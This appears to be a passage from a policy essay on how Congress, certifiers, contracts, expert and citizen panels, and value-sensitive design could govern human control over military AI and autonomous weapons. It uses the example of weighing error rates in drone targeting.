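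This division matches each decision to the people best placed to make it, and it makes failures easier to trace. It depends on Congress writing meaningful limits. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes a critic of Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act who considers its undefined standard of "appropriate" human judgment a loophole. Slotkin's bill would also let the defense secretary waive its limit on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. The Senate's defense bill has no such waiver, but it keeps the word "appropriate". In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

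The bills also offer little guidance on what a certification test must show or who should run it. Slotkin's waiver would require an error rate no higher than that of human operators doing similar work. An early version of the Pentagon's Maven software would not have met that standard. According to Just Security, human analysts identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while the software did so 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snowfall.

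Software that matches humans on total errors can still do more harm, so comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose that in the same trial, human operators miss 12 military trucks and wrongly mark 4 civilian ones for attack, while the software misses 4 and wrongly marks 12. Both make 16 errors. If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed threat, the humans cause 12 + 4 × 19 = 88 units of harm and the software causes 4 + 12 × 19 = 232. Elected officials should choose how much weight each kind of error gets, because a certifier who chose would be making the value judgment as well as checking the machine.

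Certifiers would also need money and independence. Besides cutting its testing office, the Pentagon has sharply reduced its work on the risk of civilian harm, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Many qualified experts work for the companies whose products they would judge, so Congress would need to fund a permanent staff and bar its members from certifying a recent employer's weapon.

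Contracts would still have a role. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends using procurement to turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements, and pairing it with oversight structures inside defense companies. Tillipman objects to contracts that replace public rules. A contract that turns a rule from Congress into requirements for engineers avoids much of that problem.

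Rutter would go further and create a standing panel of industry representatives, military leaders, and people from government, law and civil society to set binding standards, including the minimum human control required before AI can authorize lethal force. The panel would bring together people who seldom meet, but voters couldn't remove most of its members, and companies would help write rules for their own products. The panel would be easier to defend if it advised Congress and published its disagreements.

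### Citizen panels and value-sensitive design

A citizen panel could ease some of the doubts about whether the public knows enough. Organizers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to question experts from different sides, and ask for recommendations. Ireland used a citizens' assembly of this kind before its 2018 referendum on abortion. A panel on military AI could consider questions that are poorly suited to a poll, such as whether an approval should expire when a drone loses its communications link.

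The panel's members would, by design, know more than most voters, but they could no longer claim to express what most voters currently think. The organizers would influence the panel through their choice of experts, and the Pentagon might withhold classified error rates. A panel should therefore advise legislators, who could be required to respond publicly to its recommendations.

Value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and other researchers developed in the 1990s, brings moral questions into engineering. Designers identify everyone a product will affect, study what those people value, and turn the results into technical requirements. The people affected by the drone would include the operator and the families who use the road. If operators say they feel rushed, the engineers might make the screen show the evidence before the button to approve the strike appears.

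The method lets foreign civilians, who can't vote in the country's elections, take part in the design process, although designers may be unable to interview people in a future war zone. It doesn't determine whose values prevail when they conflict. A commander may want the drone to finish its attack after losing its link, while people living near the road want it to leave. If Congress hasn't chosen between them, the engineers running the process will have to, which gives them a final say that nobody intended.
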